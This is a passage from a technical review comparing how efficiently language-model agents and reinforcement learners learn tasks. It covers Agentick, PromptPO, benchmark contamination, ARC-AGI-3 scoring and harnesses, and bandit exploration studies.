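| Generalisation (3) | 0.350 | **0.437** | 0.163 | 0.327 |
| Multi-agent (5) | 0.348 | 0.150 | **0.432** | 0.134 |
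| Overall | **0.447** | 0.309 | 0.287 | 0.228 |

GPT-5 mini's lead over PPO is too small to matter. The overall score gives each category equal weight, so the three generalisation puzzles together count as much as the nine planning puzzles. Weighting each puzzle equally would narrow the gap, giving scores of about 0.301 and 0.295. PPO's 95% confidence interval also runs from 0.21 to 0.37.

GPT-5 mini did best relative to the other agents in generalisation, the category most relevant to the claim that language models cope better with unfamiliar situations. The agent has to infer a rule from a few demonstrations, get through a maze that changes during the episode, or find its way when the observations contain errors. GPT-5 mini scored more than twice as high as PPO, though on only three puzzles. PPO scored highest in the multi-agent category, where the tasks include herding sheep and escaping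 from pursuers. The other characters follow fixed scripts, which may be why long practice against them helped.

The fine-tuned model is the most efficient of the three when measured by training steps. It trained on about 1,200 times fewer steps than PPO and scored much higher. However, every example came with a good answer from a program that could already solve the puzzle. The model's score was still rising when the examples ran out, from 0.354 with 120,000 to 0.447 with 250,000. Berseth did not train a network with random weights on the same examples, so we don't know how much pretraining contributed.

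Most of what Qwen learned from the examples was specific to the puzzles. Fine-tuning more than doubled its navigation score but raised its generalisation score only from 0.327 to 0.350. The frozen model had depended heavily on written reasoning before each move, but the fine-tuned model no longer needed it, scoring 0.447 without reasoning and 0.444 with it.

All the agents got worse as the puzzles became harder. These are their success rates:

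| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert | Relative fall, easy to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B | 64.7% | 46.7% | 36.9% | 30.3% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini, frozen | 49.4% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% | 62% |
| PPO | 60.6% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, frozen | 44.5% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 9.8% | 78% |

PPO beat GPT-5 mini on the easy puzzles and lost at every other level. The frozen Qwen model's success rate fell almost as steeply as PPO's as the puzzles got harder, so pretraining does not guarantee a gentler decline. Each level had its own PPO network, so PPO's decline was not a failure to transfer skills from easy puzzles to hard ones. The networks for the harder levels did not learn their puzzles in two million steps. More training might not have helped much, because periodic checks showed success on the hard puzzles rising from 16.7% after half a million steps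 to 24.3% after one and a half million, and then no further.

PPO also had some human help, since somebody had to design intermediate rewards for progress on each puzzle. With a reward only at the end, PPO scored 0.074 after half a million steps, compared with 0.226 with the intermediate rewards.

### What held the frozen models back

The harness gave the frozen models only the current grid, with no record of earlier moves, whereas PPO received the last four frames. It also limited each of the frozen models' replies to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words. GPT-5 mini and the other commercial models ran at temperature 0, the setting at which a model picks its most probable answer. If a move changes nothing, such a model receives the same grid again and will probably repeat the move, perhaps until time runs out.

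These limits matter most for the negative results. On five of the eight reasoning puzzles, none of the three commercial models solved a single hard episode. One of the five was Lights Out, in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. Berseth concludes that prompting alone cannot produce systematic search or keep track of a changing situation. But 75 words leave little room to search for a solution to a large board, and a model can't track its moves without a record of them. The models might do much better in a harness with memory and room to reason. Agentick supports such harnesses, but Berseth tested only the two without memory.

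The models were also small, because Berseth used the economy versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to save money. Even among these, the choice of model could matter a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 76% of the hard episodes of a puzzle about managing energy supplies, and GPT-5 mini solved 12%. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the Door Key program in the experiment by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, is a generation newer than GPT-5 mini. The score of 0.309 is therefore better read as a minimum for language-model agents than as an estimate of their ability.

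The agents also differed in computation and information. GPT-5 mini's pretraining had used a lot of computation, and it received the goal in words. PPO had to infer the goal from rewards, and some squares in its images could be hidden behind others. But PPO could practise, unlike GPT-5 mini, which was frozen. Some of these differences favour GPT-5 mini and others favour PPO, and Agentick doesn't measure how large each effect is.

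### When the model writes the policy

A language model does not have to choose every move itself. It can write a program that chooses them, and the program then plays without using any more tokens. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, tested this approach with a method called PromptPO and the model Gemini 3 Pro. It works in rounds:

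1. The model reads a description of the observations and actions, and the code of the reward function. It does not receive the rules by which actions change the world.
2. It writes a function that will summarise each rollout, for example by listing the smallest and largest rewards.
3. It writes ten candidate policies in Python. Each takes an observation and returns an action.
4. The software runs all ten in the environment and picks the one with the highest average return.
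5. The model reads that policy's returns and summary, comments on how it compares with earlier attempts, and writes ten more. If a program crashes, the model gets the error message and rewrites the code.

In each environment, the researchers compared PromptPO with the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that had done best there. The algorithms included PPO and SAC, which is widely used for robot control.

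| Environments | PromptPO against the best reinforcement learner |
|---|---|
| NoiseWorld, five new grid worlds | Equal returns, with over ten times fewer steps on average. Neither solved two of the boards |
| Point Maze, steering a ball through a new maze | Equal return, with about seven times fewer steps |
| Meta-World, four robot-arm tasks | Equal on three and better on one, with fewer steps on all four |
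| MuJoCo, six simulated bodies and machines | Worse on four. Fewer steps on one, and a similar return with many more steps on the other |
| Insulin dosing, pandemic rules and motorway merging | Better final returns on insulin and merging. Over 60 times fewer steps on pandemic rules |

PromptPO equalled or beat the best reinforcement learner in 15 of the 19 environments. It used fewer steps in 14, and less than a tenth as many in 11. These totals include the two NoiseWorld boards that neither method solved, where PromptPO only reached the same poor result sooner. Without those two, it did at least as well in 13 of 17.

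The researchers' blog post, *When are LLM’s sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?* (2026), describes NoiseWorld, in which an agent has 100 steps to cross a 10-by-10 grid. It loses a point per step and gains 1,000 at the goal. Some squares are walls, some hold the agent in place at random, some may send it back to the start, and some end the episode with a loss of 1,000 points. The model sees a number for each type of square but isn't told what the numbers mean.

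Gemini's programs handled this by estimating from experience, as they played, how moves from different squares turned out, and using the estimates to plan. Some used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest path. Others used value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the future reward from each square. The prompt suggested neither method. The best policy on these boards was among the first ten, so later rounds of revision did not improve on it. But in Point Maze, the first programs were not good enough, and revision improved them.

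On the two unsolved boards, the agent gets a bonus at the goal only if it has first visited one special square and then another. Otherwise, reaching the goal ends the episode with no bonus. The agent gets no sign of progress until it completes the whole sequence, and neither method found it. When the researchers told Gemini about the two squares on one of these boards, it wrote a nearly optimal policy. It would be hard to give the same advice to a standard reinforcement learner.

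The four losses were all in MuJoCo, where the agent sets the torque, or twisting force, at each joint. In Meta-World, the agent chooses how far to move the robot's hand, and built-in software works out the joints. For both, Gemini wrote proportional controllers, which push harder the further something is from its target. That is a natural way to move a hand to a door handle, but making a simulated cheetah run requires the joints to work together in a rhythm, which is harder to describe in words or in a short program. The limit may not be permanent. The coding agent in the experiment by Zhang, Cui and colleagues did slightly better than PPO on a two-legged walker, though with a newer model and a different set-up.

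PromptPO also read the code of the reward function, which its competitors couldn't see. A reinforcement learner receives only the numbers that the function returns. In Point Maze, Gemini could therefore work out from the start that the ball had to reach the goal, whose coordinates were in each observation. SAC had to learn by trial and error that those coordinates mattered. The approach may fail when the reward is a neural network, such as a learned model of human preferences, because there is no readable rule to reason about.

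The baselines were chosen with some care, however. For NoiseWorld, the researchers tried 81 settings of PPO on each board, three times each, and kept the best. They did not count the steps spent on that search, which favours PPO in the comparison. For QR-DQN, another baseline, they used the default settings to save time and computation.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill describe the comparison as deliberately unequal, because they wanted to know how far pretraining can replace experience of a task. They point out that a practitioner is free to use a pretrained model. This is the engineer's view of the data, in which only new experience counts. PromptPO supports this view well on tasks the model can reason about in words and code.

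### Whether the models had seen the tasks before

Most benchmarks are public, so a language model may have read about them, or even read their solutions, during pretraining. This contamination could make recall look like fast learning. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found a clear case in the large Point Maze, where a reinforcement learner has to find the walls by bumping into them. Gemini had no internet access, but it reproduced the maze's default map from the public documentation.

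The researchers replaced the map with a new one, and PromptPO still matched SAC with about a seventh as many steps. They also used a language model to search the generated policies for other copied solutions or privileged information. They could do this because the policies are readable programs, unlike the weights of a neural network. This search can catch a copied map, but it would probably miss a well-chosen number memorized from someone else's controller.

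Thirteen of the 19 environments were public ones in their usual form. The other six were the NoiseWorld boards and the new maze, and two of these were not solved by any agent. The remaining four provide the evidence least open to the contamination objection. In all four, PromptPO matched the best reinforcement learner with far fewer steps, so memorised solutions cannot explain its whole advantage.

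But all four involve finding a way through a grid or a maze, and textbooks are full of methods for that. A model that can't recall the answer for a new layout may still recall a method for finding it. This weakens the claim that language models cope with tasks unlike any in their training. It doesn't weaken the claim that pretraining reduces how much experience an agent needs, since knowing useful methods is part of what pretraining is supposed to provide.

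Familiarity with a task does not guarantee success either. Researchers have used the MuJoCo environments for years, yet PromptPO lost on four of the six. This may be because most published solutions are trained networks, which a language model cannot write out from memory as a short program. Lights Out is an old puzzle, but GPT-5 mini solved none of the hard episodes under Agentick's harness.

The risk varies among the older benchmarks. PaLM came out in April 2022, three months before WebShop, so its training data is unlikely to include WebShop solutions. ALFWorld had been public since 2020 and DiLu's driving simulator since 2018, and neither study rules out that its model was trained on text about these environments.

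Contamination will become harder to rule out as people publish more solutions. Agentick's test seeds, evaluation code and oracle recordings are public, so future models can train on them. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill recommend environments with randomly generated rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive grid games, keeps some of its environments private.

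## Learning unfamiliar games in as few moves as people

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 to measure how quickly an agent can work out an unfamiliar game. Anyone can play 25 of the games, but the foundation keeps the other 110 private so that models cannot read their solutions on the web.

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The controls vary by game and can include up to five keys, clicking on a square and undoing a move. No instructions explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. In a game called ls20, the player has to steer around a map and bring a symbol to a matching object, changing the symbol along the way. In vc33, the player changes the volume of several objects until they reach the right heights.

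The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, says that its designers used only what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, one shape can be inside another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of real things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". This removes much of the advantage that a language model had in Door Key.

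The designers also tried to make the games unlike each other. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. Every game has several levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic idea, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Beyond the first level, a random player should win no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

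### Counting moves against a human baseline

The score is relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. It compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline. Only moves that reach the game count as actions, so the agent can think, run code and reread its notes for free. For level $l$, the score is

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

where $h_l$ is the human baseline and $a_l$ is the agent's count. If the baseline is 40 actions and the agent takes 80, the ratio is 0.5 and the agent gets 25% for the level. If it takes 400, it gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for a lot of poor play. (As printed, the formula allows 1.15², or 132%, for a level, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.)

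Later levels count for more. If a game has $n$ levels and the agent completes the first $k$, its score for the game is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1\,S_1+2\,S_2+\dots+n\,S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

with $S_l=0$ for any level it didn't complete. The first term is a cap, so an agent can't get full marks for a game by playing only part of it brilliantly. The total score is the average over all games.

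If an agent matches the human baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck, it scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. RHAE therefore mainly measures sample efficiency, and a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent failed to finish the games.

A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranked those who completed it by their number of actions and used the upper median, such as the third of five, as the baseline. People who failed the level don't affect the baseline. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one, though six or more finished many of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two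 settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How language models overtook the small network

Before the full launch, the foundation held a 30-day competition in which entrants could practise on three public games and were judged on three hidden ones. ARC Prize published the results in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* in August 2025.

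| Entry | Method | Score | Levels completed | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network that learns as it plays | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Fluxonian | Language model with a domain-specific language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of visited states, with a small network to rank moves | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play with a language model | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |

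StochasticGoose, an agent from Tufa Labs, used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and it tried those actions more often. This avoided many wasted moves, although the agent didn't learn which changes were useful. In the game vc33, it still made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it found out what it could click on.

Fluxonian combined a language model with a domain-specific language, a small formal vocabulary for describing one kind of problem. It used about 2,400 actions per completed level, while StochasticGoose used about 14,200. The comparison is rough because the totals include failed attempts and StochasticGoose got further into the games, where levels are harder. Still, Fluxonian outscored Blind Squirrel while completing fewer than half as many levels, which suggests that the language model was already the more sample-efficient learner on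 the few levels it could solve.

Slow trial and error did worse after the preview partly because ARC Prize set out to exclude it. ARC Prize concluded that random search could beat some of the preview games too easily, and it designed the later games to resist it. In its own tests of frontier models, it also stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. If a person needs 50 actions, the limit is 250, and StochasticGoose would have reached it in vc33 before learning where to click. An agent at the limit could score at most 4% on that level anyway, but stopping it also keeps it from later levels, where it might have done better.

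Language models also did poorly on the new games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Each model was told little more than that it was playing a game and should try to win. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on the private games.

Scores then rose sharply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, and that it used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results the foundation announced on 4 December, when GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%.

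| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which news coverage often compared, came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, and changing the harness raised its score to 99.9%.

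The foundation also runs a competition on the site Kaggle with a prize fund for open-source entries. ARC Prize doesn't allow internet access during the evaluation, so entrants can't use commercial models such as Astra. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won again, this time with a score of 72.56%. No one won the $700,000 grand prize.

By then Tufa Labs had stopped using the small network. ARC Prize describes The Duck, the team's entry for a milestone prize in June, as a spiritual successor to StochasticGoose. It runs Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, which plays each game by writing and running short Python programs. The agents that won the second and third prizes also used a language model, but to choose the next few actions from pictures of the grid.

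Imitation learning is missing from these results because entrants have no recordings of people playing the private games. The foundation released a program that replays recorded human moves, which scores 100% on the public games but has nothing to replay in a private one. An imitator trained on many similar games might learn something more general, such as how people explore, but none of these results test that.

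### How a model with fixed weights learns a game

Astra's weights did not change while it played. A language model chooses each word based on all the text it is given, called its context, so a new observation can affect its behaviour immediately. If the model presses a key, sees a red block move left, and writes that down, every later choice can take the note into account. This is called in-context learning. It is fast because one observation can be enough, but the model loses what it has learned if the note disappears from its context.

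The original harness lost much of this information. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 grids of 4,096 squares each. An agent could easily forget what it had learned on the first level before it needed it on the fourth.

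OpenAI changed two settings to keep the private reasoning and to replace deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text. The Provider Adapter that ARC Prize later used for Astra does both.

For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning before each move. TNW notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That was 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

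Good notes can record a game's rules as well as its events. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. Fluxonian attempted something similar in 2025 with its domain-specific language, but Astra devised its own.

Several teams had already built harnesses that make a model write such rules as a program. The best results came from Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe as having a model play like a physicist. It works roughly like this:

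1. The model decides what the coloured squares represent, for example which of them form an object and which properties of the object matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes those objects.
3. The harness checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened in the game so far.
4. The model plans a route to the likely goal inside the program, plays it in the real game, and revises the program if something unexpected happens.

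The fourth step explains much of the efficiency, because once the program is right, the agent can try thousands of imaginary moves without taking any real ones. DreamerV3 also practiced on imaginary moves in Door Key, but it had to learn its model of the world by adjusting a network's weights, which took far more experience. A language model can write down a plausible rule after seeing a block move once or twice, because its prior already includes many ideas about how games tend to work and it needs only enough evidence to choose between them.

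Schema scored 95.35% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% with two Claude models. These scores somewhat overstate its first-attempt performance, because the team reran any game on which the first attempt scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result. *ARC-AGI-3* was meant to measure performance on a first encounter with a game, and a second attempt gives the agent another chance to get lucky. An agent in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reached 85.1% with Sol by a related method. It must submit a prediction with every group of actions, so the actions also test the prediction.

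Other harnesses help the model use its past experience instead of predicting ahead. A team at Duke University let the model search its whole history of moves and grids with Python code, so it didn't have to keep everything in its context. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Its weights don't change during a game, and it has no trained method of exploration. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on one graphics processor.

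### Which parts of the harness matter

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games allow a rough estimate of how much memory and rule-writing each contribute, since the model stayed the same. Better memory raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The more elaborate harnesses raised it to 85% or 95%, so the rule models and other additions seem to account for most of the gain. However, the teams also allowed different amounts of computation and, in Schema's case, second attempts. For this reason, the NVIDIA team calls its own comparison with the bare model only indicative.

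Astra needed much less help than Sol. With only better memory added, it scored higher on the private games than Sol did on the easier public ones with Schema. Astra seems to do on its own what the harness had to organise for Sol. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted something like this when the benchmark came out, citing step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of how OpenAI's models work.

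The competition entries also suggest that hand-built components can make an agent perform worse. Tufa Labs found that its hand-made tools hurt The Duck's performance and that letting the model improvise worked better. The team that won third prize in June had built a system to generate several candidate actions and choose between them, but ARC Prize notes that the team's best run had this system switched off. Frieder concludes that no single component is responsible for a top score.

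Researchers also disagree over whether the difficulty lies in seeing the game or in thinking about it. A person can take in a 64-by-64 grid at a glance, but a language model may receive it as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines scores on the benchmark. Tufa Labs' experience suggests the same, since the team credits its progress to better base models and to giving the model images as well as text.

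The foundation takes the opposite view. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one public game without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke team's harness, so it must have been able to read the grid. This is a good argument for that game, but Opus scored 0% both with and without the harness on another game, which the team had not seen when it built the harness. Opus may have misread the grid there or misunderstood the rules. The foundation took the contrast between the two games as evidence that a harness designed around a few games doesn't carry over reliably to others.

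This is why the foundation wanted its official scores to come from a model with as little help as possible. In its view, a general intelligence shouldn't need special handling for each new task. OpenAI replied that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that its products let them do so by default. Both arguments are reasonable. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter makes more sense for measuring how efficiently a language-model agent can learn, because an agent includes its software and nothing in this software is specific to the games. That reason doesn't apply to a harness that people designed after studying the public games.

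### What the move count leaves out

RHAE does not include the cost of thinking. Astra's run in the Provider Adapter cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 private games. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or between $13 and $21 a game. People were far cheaper by this measure, but the gap may not last, as the NVIDIA team's agent cost only about $13 for each public game.

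Thinking more can also save money. In the Standard harness, Astra's run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while its run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. The maximum-effort run finished in fewer moves, so it needed fewer calls to the model. Counting actions is most useful where an action is slow, expensive or dangerous. In a fast simulator, an agent that wastes a hundred thousand moves may still cost less.

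The human testers also had different incentives, because they earned money for solving games within a 90-minute session. This encouraged them to work quickly but gave them little reason to limit their moves, since pressing a key just to see what happened took only a second. Those who succeeded took a median of about eight minutes. If the foundation had paid them to use as few actions as possible, they would probably have thought longer and explored less freely, and Astra's lead might have been smaller.

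A more serious concern is that the games may not have been unfamiliar. The private games are hidden, but a company could generate large numbers of similar ones and train a model on those. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could invent tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that succeeded, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the companies intended it. As evidence, it cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers and referred to the benchmark's correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark's name.

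We can't tell from Astra's scores whether something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3. A jump from 7.8% to 62.7% between models released within a few months of each other could come from a general improvement or from targeted practice. At least one team in the competition trained for the task to some extent, as one of Frieder's selected submissions used weights trained by reinforcement learning, though not on the test games.

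Heavy practice on similar games doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's results as well, because a model with that practice would probably have scored more than 7.8% in the Standard harness. With the same weights and a better memory, Sol came within ten points of the average human tester on the public games, and with rule-writing software it did far better. This suggests that Sol already had most of the ability it needed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the public games are easier and had been available for about four months.

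It is also unclear how much of the ability comes from pretraining. The models that scored under 1% in March were also pretrained on enormous amounts of text. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without a reasoning stage still do poorly on the foundation's first benchmark, from 2019, and progress came from models that reason at length before answering. Developers train models to reason this way largely with reinforcement learning. So the agent that learns these games efficiently combines pretraining, reinforcement learning and a harness with a good memory, and the experiments don't show how it would perform without pretraining.

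Pretraining on text may not be essential for every puzzle of this kind. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous benchmark. That is well below the winning score of 91.25% on the private leaderboard, but above the 24% that won the year before. In ARC-AGI-2, however, the solver has to infer a rule from a few worked examples. It doesn't have to explore or discover a goal, which took StochasticGoose most of its quarter of a million moves.

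The games are also simpler than most situations in which people want to use agents. The games pause between moves, so an agent can think for minutes without penalty. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment can be enough to establish a rule. A person can usually finish each game in a few minutes, so an agent never has to follow a plan for hours. It also never faces an opponent who adapts to it.

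## Exploration, long games and strong opponents

The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic. When the same action can have different results, an agent has to decide how long to keep testing an option that has done badly so far, and whether to try one it knows nothing about. It has to balance exploration, which means acting to learn something, against exploitation, which means using what it already knows to earn a reward.

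### Ten buttons and fifty presses

Researchers study this trade-off with multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma 2, a family of Google models from 2024, a set of 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons and 50 presses. Each button had its own average payoff, partly hidden by random noise, and the prompt listed earlier presses and their rewards. For comparison, they ran UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that in its usual form presses the button with the highest value of

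$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average reward from button $a$ so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and $t$ is the number of presses in total. Suppose that after 22 presses, the red button has averaged 0.5 over 20 presses and the blue one 0.3 over two. Red gets 1.06 and blue gets 2.06, so UCB presses blue, because two presses are too few to rule it out. A button that nobody has pressed counts as infinitely promising.

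The Gemma models were consistently greedy, favouring the best of the few buttons they had tried so far. With ten buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5 on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried four. They tried hardly any new ones after the tenth press. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

Greediness can be the better choice when an agent has little time left to explore. With 20 buttons, the two larger models lost less reward over the 50 presses than UCB did, because UCB has to try every button once before it can favour any. Schmied and colleagues treat this result as an artefact of the short test, which is fair if the aim is to measure exploration, but many real tasks are short too.

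The researchers then asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculation gave the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only about a quarter of the time and pressed the best button it had already tried 64% of the time. This failure to act on its own calculation is the knowing-doing gap. Under the study's definitions, these two choices differ only when the calculation gives a button the model hasn't tried, so the gap is mostly a failure to try new buttons.

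The smallest model nearly always repeated an action that appeared many times in its history, regardless of the reward that action had earned. Small imitation learners have a similar "copycat" bias, and Schmied and colleagues suggest that pretraining, which is also a form of imitation, may be the cause. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this repetition but was still greedy.

Training on rewards fixed part of the problem. After 30,000 updates on a pool of 512 bandits, the smallest model tried about 50% of the ten buttons on new bandits, up from 40%, and an extra reward for trying each new button raised this to 70%. In tic-tac-toe, the same kind of training raised the model's average result against a random player from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win. Against a strong search program, the model went from losing nearly every game to drawing, though it needed a list of legal moves to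 play well.

Training by imitation worked better than training on reward in the bandit tasks. A model trained on 32,000 recordings of UCB, a standard exploration algorithm, lost about as little reward as UCB itself. Making the models try every button once at the start also helped a great deal. On their own, they did not gather the information they needed, though they could usually choose well once they had it.

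Reward training can also make exploration worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents into text worlds without a task and measured how many of the important places, objects and situations they discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them before training on task rewards and 18.8% afterwards. This may differ from the bandit result because pressing a new button in a bandit can increase the reward within the same episode, whereas a household chore with a fixed goal rewards going straight to the goal.

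### Whether newer models explore better

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in April 2026 to find out which kind of mistake matters more. The agent had to move around a partly hidden grid and complete small tasks, some of which could only be done after others. Symbols replaced meaningful names, so knowledge of subjects such as cooking didn't help.

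The researchers counted a step as an error if no sensible strategy would include it, such as moving away from every useful square or circling through squares already visited. If the agent knew of no task it could complete, it needed to explore, so the error was an exploration error. If the final goal was ready and the agent knew where it was, the error was an exploitation error. If either exploring or completing a known task would have been reasonable, the error counted as both.

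Exploration errors strongly predicted success across the models ($R^2=0.947$, on a logarithmic scale), while exploitation errors barely predicted it ($R^2=0.006$). This is partly due to the design, since an agent can't complete tasks it never finds. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded every time.

Poor memory caused much of the weaker models' trouble. When the harness gave GPT-4.1 an organised record of the map and its tasks, its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration errors fell by more than 80%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved from 51.9% to 88.9%. Meaningful names had mixed effects, since prior knowledge can guide a search but also end it too early. In a version about cooking pasta, they raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 15% to 45%, but Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more exploration errors.

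Noise still causes problems for more recent agents. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a limited budget for simulated laboratory tests, in which a high reading could mean a good candidate or just luck. Three used most of the budget to retest candidates they had already found. Another made the opposite mistake and trusted single readings. On an artificial set of candidates, every model ended with a worse choice than a basic scripted strategy did. These were minimal agents without tools. A list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, just as a better record had helped with the grid.

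Agents can also settle on a partner too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents. They typically chose one within the first few rounds and stuck with it, even when it was the worse one. UCB tried both and then mostly used the better one.

The failure with Gemma 2 is old, but the problem remains. A strong model with good notes can now explore well in an environment that doesn't change, but a simple formula may still do better when the evidence is unreliable. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that language models were worse than simple linear regression at choosing the best option from past results, but useful for suggesting options to try when there were many and they had meaningful descriptions. This suggests using a language model to propose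 options and a statistical method to choose among them.

### Letting a small network explore first

One such division gives the exploration to a tiny network with no pretraining. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, call their method SCOUT. It has three stages:

1. A "scout" network with about 10,000 weights learns a puzzle by reinforcement learning.
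2. The trained scout plays 4,000 games. Software turns the recordings into text, and a language model trains to imitate them.
3. The language model practises the puzzle itself and trains on the rewards, now with written reasoning before each move.

The puzzles included a 4-by-4 Sudoku, a small Rubik's Cube and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 1 and cover ten versions of six puzzles.

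| Agent | Average | Cube after three turns | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no training | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, rewards only | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, imitating the scout | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, full SCOUT | **0.86** | 0.90 | **0.97** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, frozen | 0.60 | 0.16 | **0.97** |
| Scout alone, trained with DQN | 0.83 | **0.91** | 0.80 |

Qwen almost never solved a Sudoku at first, so it learned very little from rewards alone. Imitating the scout raised its success rate to 29%, and training on rewards could then improve it further. The theory of information in rewards predicts this pattern. On the cube, training took 9.6 GPU-hours with SCOUT, compared with 24.0 when the language model was trained on rewards alone.

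But in the last row of the table, the language model did no better than the scout, which had learned the cube in about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Training the language model took a further 9.6 GPU-hours. For someone who only wants to solve that cube, the scout alone is enough.

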